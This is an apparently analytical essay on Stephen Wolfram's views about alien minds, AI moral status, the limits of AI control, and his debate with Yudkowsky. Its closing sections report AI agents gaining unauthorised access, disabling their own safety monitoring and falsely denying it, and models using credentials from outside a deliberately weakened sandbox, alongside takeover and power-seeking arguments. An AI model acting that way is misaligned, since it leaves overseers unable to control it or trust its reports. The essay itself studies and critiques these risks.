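Wolfram does offer an account of why human consciousness forms a single stream. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025), he suggests that brains may have evolved to decide where an animal should go next. An animal can't go in two directions at once, so its brain has to reduce the input from millions of sensors to one sequence of decisions. On this view, conscious experience depends on a limitation, and a system that computed more freely wouldn't have a mind like ours. Closer to Truth's *Wolfram's Consciousness in the Ruliad* quotes his wider aim of turning questions about consciousness into concrete ones about mathematics,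 computation or logic. He has made some progress on why experience is single, but none of this explains why there is any experience at all.

### Near minds and alien minds

Wolfram gives each mind a position in the ruliad. The distance between two positions is roughly the effort of translating between their ways of computing. People who think alike are close together, animals are further away, and alien minds are further still. He puts LLMs near people because they were trained on billions of pages of human writing. He says AIs "untethered by human input" would move far from us in the ruliad, and most of what they did would look random and pointless to us, as most of nature does.

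So far this idea of distance is mostly a metaphor, since he gives no figure for how far a cat or an LLM is from a person. The case for placing LLMs close to us also rests mainly on what they write. In the 2025 essay he says that a neural network can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no word in any language. People get by with about 30,000 common words. An LLM could therefore be much further from us in how it works than its writing suggests.

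In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (July 2023), Wolfram tried to show what lies beyond human concepts. He used an image generator that starts with random noise and gradually removes it to match a description. In his setup, the possible images formed a space of 2,304 dimensions. He started at "a cat in a party hat" and moved away in various directions. The cats became stranger, then sometimes only the hat was left, and farther out he found images that no word describes. He calls the recognisable region "cat island" and the regions between such islands "interconcept space".

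He estimates that one island takes up about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the whole space. That fraction is less dramatic than it sounds, because in so many dimensions volume falls extremely fast as width decreases. A region with the same shape as the whole space but 55% of its width would take up about the same fraction.

Wolfram then altered the network itself, which had 391 modules and nearly a billion weights. He set all the weights in one module to zero and asked for the cat again. Sometimes only the cat's expression changed, and sometimes the result was pure noise. The effect was hard to predict from the module's position. When he mixed a little more randomness into every weight at each stage, the cat faded away.

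He presents these pictures as the mental imagery of an alien mind. They could equally be the output of a damaged human-like mind, and he himself compares them to the work of stroke patients who draw only half of a clock. He also grants that the changes cover only small distances in the ruliad. The experiment shows that human vocabulary covers very little of what even a human-trained system can produce, but it gives no reason to think that anything experiences the images.

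In the 2025 essay, Wolfram asks what a brain with many more than our 100 billion neurons could do. He expects it to hold more concepts and use more pockets of reducibility. Its language might need less grammar, because single words could replace whole phrases. It might control machines that we can't. People can fly helicopters, for example, but they couldn't manage quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the flying. It could also connect fields that no single person has time to learn. But it would still have limited computing power and a single thread of experience, so he thinks it would find the same basic laws of physics. Irreducible computation would put some things beyond any brain of this type, however large.

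The Principle of Computational Equivalence implies that a translator must exist even for a mind too alien for us to understand. But the translator might have to do an irreducible amount of computation, and then no mind like ours could carry out the whole translation. Wolfram expects that we could still understand parts of it, wherever there are pockets of reducibility.

### What could give an AI rights?

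None of the chapter titles for the February 2024 episode mentions AI rights. Wolfram's most explicit statement on them comes from a July 2015 interview with Byron Reese of Gigaom, which Wolfram (2015) includes in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*. Reese asked how long it would take for the rights of AIs to become a mainstream topic, and Wolfram guessed "more like a decade". He expected disputes about responsibility to come first, such as who is to blame when a self-driving car goes wrong and whether a bot could exist without an owner.

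Wolfram thought attitudes would change when bots began to preserve something of people who had died. Such a bot might keep developing by itself, and people would find it harder to say that it was just a thing to switch off. He didn't expect anyone to seriously discuss rights for "generic cellular automata" for a long time, if ever. He compared rights for things with no connection to our civilisation to "animism turned into a legal system".

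This is mostly a forecast of how people will feel, and it leaves open what they would owe to an AI. Wolfram came closer to that question in *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*, which he gave at a New York University conference in October 2016. He said there is "no bright line between intelligence and mere computation". He added that the weather really does have a mind of its own, though an alien one with no connection to human goals. In Edge's *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, he explained that he had once assumed brains must do far more sophisticated computations than the fluids in the atmosphere, but had concluded that they don't. He also said at the conference that there is no ultimate ethics. One could list possible goals as one lists possible programs, and only our biology and history favour some over others.

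If sophisticated computation were enough for moral status, a thunderstorm would have as strong a claim as a person. Wolfram avoids this result by giving weight to a system's connection with human life. But in a January 2026 livestream, he called intelligence a "disembodied, abstract computational phenomenon" and guessed that a digital copy of a person would have the same inner experience as the original (Wolfram, 2026). If that guess is right, the copy's experience would be a reason to treat it well, even if nobody recognised the person in it.

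The two grounds lead to the same conclusion about a perfect copy but to different conclusions in other cases. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative has a strong connection to human history but may feel nothing. An alien creature in pain has no such connection, yet it would be hard to justify ignoring its pain for that reason. This issue has long been central to arguments about animals. Jeremy Bentham wrote in the eighteenth century that the question was whether animals could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk.

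Computational equivalence concerns what a system is able to compute, so it doesn't settle who can suffer. A laptop can in principle run any program. If the right computation is enough to produce a mind, one of those programs would simulate a person in pain. That is no reason to think a laptop is in pain while it runs a spreadsheet. Similarly, the weather could match the brain in computing power without ever doing what the brain does when someone is hurt.

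This reply works even if Wolfram is right about digital copies. The copy would feel what the original felt because it carried out the same process, not because both could run any program. Other philosophers reject the guess about copies. John Searle argued that simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet.

A being also needs interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it. Rule 30 has no interests, because a cell turning black is neither good nor bad for it.

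Wolfram's observer theory could supply a better dividing line than computing power, although he doesn't use it that way in these statements. Its criteria are whether a system compresses a great deal of input, does a lot of its own processing and keeps a single thread of experience. The weather would probably fail. An LLM passes in part, since it reduces a long text to one token at a time, which Wolfram compares to the way a brain settles on its next action. He also notes that brains learn while they think, whereas current LLMs learn first. But these criteria concern how a system handles information, and an LLM could meet all those that can be checked from outside without caring whether anyone switched it off.

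## Whether AI can be controlled, and how dangerous it is

An AI that doesn't care whether anyone switches it off can still do damage, so it matters how far people can control it. Wolfram put his argument in writing in March 2023, the month his MindFest lecture came out. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, reasons roughly like this:

1. A powerful AI performs irreducible computation. If it didn't, it would leave most of what computers can do unused.
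2. No shortcut therefore reveals everything the AI will do. People have to run it and see.
3. So no finite set of rules can guarantee that it never does a given harmful thing.
4. People must therefore trade power against predictability. They can restrict an AI until they know what it will do, or let it use its full abilities and accept surprises.

He says much the same in interviews. In *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*, Walker asked him whether irreducibility rules out a mathematical definition of alignment (making an AI's behaviour fit what people intend or value). Wolfram said yes, and that whatever rules people write, "There will always be an unexpected consequence." In Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he said that if an AI is restricted to predictable behaviour, "it can't do very much".

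Wolfram had faced this trade-off on his own computer. ChatGPT could write Wolfram Language code for him, but he hesitated to let it run whatever it wrote, because it might log into his accounts and send email. Forbidding it to change any file would have made it safer but much less useful.

The first step doesn't fit every AI. In the same essay, Wolfram says ChatGPT does almost exclusively "quite shallow" computation, which isn't irreducible. The argument fits agents better, which are AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves and can write and run programs.

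The third step doesn't follow from the second. Nobody can predict *everything* an irreducible process will do, but a safety guarantee concerns one thing, and irreducible processes have pockets of reducibility. For example, the left edge of rule 30 is black in every row, because the cell just outside the edge is white, with white to its left and black to its right, and the rule turns such a cell black. Wolfram's essay itself uses a cell that is always black as an example of something predictable. He needs to show that no such pocket covers the harms people care about, and irreducibility alone doesn't show that.

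### What the halting problem rules out

Wolfram links irreducibility to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it for all programs. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to write another program, D. D would read the text of any program and use H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. D would then run for ever if the prediction was that the program would stop, and would stop otherwise. If D were given its own text, H would have to predict whether D itself would stop, and D would do the opposite of what H predicted. H would therefore be wrong about D, so H can't exist.

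In 1951 Henry Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide in every case whether a program has such a property. Doing harm is one such property. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P in isolation and then deletes every file on the computer. The new program does harm only if P stops, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would also solve the halting problem.

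A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026), goes too far in concluding that nobody can build an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safety in all conditions. The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program that they built to be checked. For example, a program that only prints 0 will never delete a file. A checker may also answer "don't know", and engineers can refuse to run any program that gets this answer. They then have to write programs that the checker can verify. This makes the programs less powerful, as Wolfram says in his fourth step, but the loss may be small for one task and unacceptable for another.

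The theorems also concern programs that can run without limit, but a single pass through an LLM always stops. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer could in principle try them all to see whether any produces a given output, but in practice it would never finish. The obstacle is the amount of computation, so irreducibility describes the difficulty better than the halting problem does.

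In a livestream on 2 January 2026, Wolfram called it "kind of a hopeless thing" to expect proofs of what goes on inside a neural network (*Future of Science Technology QA January 2 2026 Transcript*, 2026). For example, he thinks nobody has any idea how to prove that a network that tells cats from dogs will never call an elephant a dog.

Part of the trouble is that nobody can define an elephant in pixels. Researchers have proved some properties of small networks where the terms can be defined exactly. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied networks of 300 artificial neurons each, designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. For most of these networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of speed and distance. An LLM is many millions of times larger, and most of what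 people want from it is hard to define exactly.

Wolfram compared the cat-and-dog network to Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a first guess. If the equation has several solutions, the starting guesses that lead to each one form regions with intricate, fractal borders. Close to a solution, though, one can easily prove where the method will end up. A network could likewise be predictable in clear cases and unpredictable in borderline ones, although an attacker would look for the latter.

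He also gave an example that counts against his pessimism. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares two items in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The most efficient ones look random, and nobody can explain step by step why they work, but Wolfram says it isn't difficult to prove that they do. By a standard theorem, a sorting network is correct for all lists if it correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s. For 16 items, this means testing 65,536 lists instead of about 21 trillion. So it can be possible to prove that a system works even if nobody understands its design.

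### Guarantees at a coarser scale

Forecasts of complicated systems usually leave out detail. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether leaving out detail can make an irreducible automaton predictable. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single black or white cell, and looked for a simpler rule that exactly describes how the new cells change.

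Rule 146 shows how this works. It turns a cell black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left or only the right one is. From a random first row it gives a disordered pattern. We can divide each row into blocks of three cells, look only at every third step, and call a block black if all three of its cells are. Under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can come only from five in the row above, which need seven in the row before that, and nine before that. So a block is black after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were black, which is rule 128, one of the simplest of the 256 rules.

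This coarse rule predicts very little, since solid blocks soon disappear from a random row. But it does imply that they never come back, and a safety guarantee is also a claim that something will never happen.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110. Rule 110 is universal, so even a system capable of any computation can be predictable in some respect. They found none for the other 16, which include rule 30, but they tried only small blocks. The 240 successes refute the idea that a system whose details are irreducible must be unpredictable at every level. They don't show that AIs have a useful coarse description, or that such a description would include whether their behavior is harmful.

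Two later papers accept that nobody can check arbitrary AIs, but draw opposite lessons. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI only from operations already proved to be aligned, and designing it to always stop after finitely many steps. But harmless operations can combine into something harmful. Reading a password file and sending an email are both harmless by themselves, but an AI that does one after the other can leak the password. The proofs would have to cover the combinations too, and no developer has built a large language model this way.

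Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, argue that full alignment is impossible for any system capable of universal computation. They would instead encourage many AIs with different leanings to compete, so that none dominates. But a group of AIs running together is itself a large computation, so if the mathematics rules out a guarantee for one AI, it also rules one out for the group. Competition might still make AI safer in practice, but experiments would have to test that. The 2024 proposal makes better use of the theorems, because they still allow proofs about systems designed to be provable.

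### AI as a force of nature

Wolfram doesn't think the lack of guarantees means AI will end in disaster, since people already live with a natural world they can neither fully predict nor control. He expects a "civilization of AIs" to operate alongside ours much as nature does, with an occasional equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age. People would have to arrange their lives so that these surprises didn't matter too much. He grants that life has had billions of years to adapt to nature but no such time to adapt to AI.

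The comparison with nature leaves out an important difference, which is that an AI pursuing a goal, unlike a hurricane, may search for gaps in whatever restrains it. Nature isn't very reassuring either, since most species that have ever lived are extinct.

The harm an unpredictable AI can do depends on what it is connected to, so Wolfram hesitated to let ChatGPT run code. A program on a computer with no network connection can't send email, even if its computation is irreducible. People can therefore limit some dangers without predicting what an AI will decide. But Wolfram expects people to connect AIs to more systems, because AIs will be cheaper than people, do better in tests, or have to act too fast for anyone to supervise them. He mentions central banks and war as possible examples.

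He also thinks many AIs would be safer than one. He told Reason that a "society of AIs is more stable than the one AI that rules them all". In the 2023 essay he argues that no AI can become the best at everything, because for any achievement one can specify, some possible program exceeds it. But to dominate, an AI would only have to beat the people and AIs that exist at the time. Wolfram partly allows for this, since he expects a balance among AIs only in the long run and sees danger in AI being concentrated in a few systems now. He also worries that AIs may pick up a "drive to win" from human writing.

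The possibility that AI will improve itself makes the short run more important, because the balance Wolfram eventually expects among AIs would be little help if one of them got far enough ahead first. After Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis worked out with the company's model Claude, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds ever better AI. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also rejected the idea that this outcome is inevitable.

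For the period before any such balance, Wolfram proposes an "AI constitution" written as far as possible in precise computational language. He bases this as much on human disagreement as on irreducibility. People want AIs to behave as people aspire to behave, not as they actually do, and different cultures have different aspirations. He suggested to Walker a menu of a couple of hundred principles, such as "An AI must always have an owner", for different groups to choose from. He expects some choices to turn out badly, and imagines people protesting against principle number 34 a few years later.

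Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*. One pointed out that after choosing principles, someone still has to make the AI follow them. Another disputed Wolfram's claim that no ethical question can be separated from everything else. This reader argued that everyone finds it easy to judge when speaking loudly is fine. It is generally fine, but not in a public library, unless the library has invited you to give a talk and has no microphone. The example also supports Wolfram's claim, because each new fact reverses the judgement and nobody could list all such facts in advance.

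Wolfram's own essay gives a good reason not to let an AI follow any constitution without human oversight. People can amend a law that turns out to have bad effects. An AI that simply carries out its constitution can't recognise a bad effect as a mistake, so people need to keep the power to amend the rules and interrupt the AI.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

In November 2024 Wolfram debated these questions with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Their debate appeared as an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (MLST, 2024), which lasts 4 hours and 19 minutes. Yudkowsky dislikes the term "AI risk", and has remarked that nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth (MIRI, 2025).

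Yudkowsky argues that developers don't know how to give an AI the goals they intend, so a powerful AI may end up with others. Even an AI without malice could be dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a detailed account by a listener who shares Yudkowsky's fears, mentions the example of an AI that has to copy a strawberry cell by cell. A commenter argued that the task might take decades of new technology and that a nuclear war in the meantime would ruin it, so the AI would have a reason to prevent one. The listener objected that disabling the weapons would be easier than taking over the world. The commenter answered that governments could repair the weapons or build new ones, and that the power to stop them permanently would amount to taking over.

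Wolfram reasoned that training leaves accidental quirks in a network, so an AI will probably have at least one goal that nobody intended. By this account, he made his best contribution when he then asked whether an arbitrary goal is lethal on average. His intuition was that it isn't. He compared goals to the shapes of mollusc shells. Nature seems to have produced nearly every possible shape, and each has some place in its environment.

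Wolfram and Yudkowsky got stuck on what it means for an AI to "want" something. Wolfram suspected Yudkowsky of treating machines as people, and when Yudkowsky spoke of bad outcomes, Wolfram asked what "bad" means. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on whether an AI wants anything. A chess program may want nothing, but it still steers the game towards checkmate and beats its opponent. People also don't need a complete theory of ethics to prefer that humanity survives. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), a blogger's account, is kinder to both men, finding that they worked hard to understand each other and succeeded by the fourth hour.

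Wolfram's question about the average goal was fair, and he ended by asking Yudkowsky for firmer rough calculations because their intuitions differed. But AI could still be dangerous even if the average goal were harmless. Suppose one unintended goal in a hundred is lethal, and 1,000 powerful AIs each have one such goal, independently. The chance that none of the goals is lethal is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The outcome would then depend on whether people and the other AIs could stop the dangerous ones. Wolfram's example of mollusc shells doesn't address this risk, because molluscs can't remake the sea to suit their shells.

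Temperament may also have played a part. Wolfram told Walker that he always asks what could go wrong, and that he becomes bolder when the worst case is "not so bad". That is a sensible way to run a company, but the worst case Yudkowsky describes is human extinction.

One commenter on the LessWrong account gave a 20% chance that within 18 months Wolfram would publicly oppose further ambitious AI research. Wolfram doesn't appear to have done so. *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2026) is an ebook reissue of his 2023 essay of the same title.

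### Statements, incidents and tests in 2026

Wolfram's public comments in 2026 were mostly about more immediate problems. In the January livestream, he called it hopeless to define "AI-generated" for a law that requires labels, since even removing red eyes from a photograph could count. He thought a narrower rule, modelled on trademark law, could work for videos that viewers might mistake for a real person. He also said scientists may use any tool but must take responsibility for the result. In *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM June 12 2026 Transcript* (2026), he agreed that technology could become so personalised that two people effectively live in different realities. He thinks social media has already started this by showing people whatever is most likely to hold their attention.

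Wolfram was more sceptical about attempts to explain a network's behaviour by finding small circuits inside it, and called the results "extremely unconvincing". He argues that training is like building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. If so, there may be no design for researchers to find. He thinks the field needs a scientific breakthrough and that his own methods offer the best chance of one, but he doesn't yet know how to achieve it.

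Rzeczpospolita's *Nikt nie wie, co się wydarzy* (2026) reported in August that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had exploited security flaws during tests and gained unauthorised access to computer systems. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

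*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, rejects the word "rogue" for such behaviour but accepts that AIs pose risks. The incidents support Wolfram's claims that capable agents surprise their makers and that the harm they can do depends on their access. They fit his comparison with the weather less well, because storms don't disable the instruments that track them.

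Developers can reduce an AI's misbehaviour even if they can't rule it out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine a program. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. This large improvement didn't require anyone to predict everything the model would do. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

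Testing also requires many trials when the acceptable failure rate is very low. If a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million consecutive trials without a failure, all of them typical of real use. When a harm must not happen even once, it is usually easier to deny the AI the access it would need to cause it.
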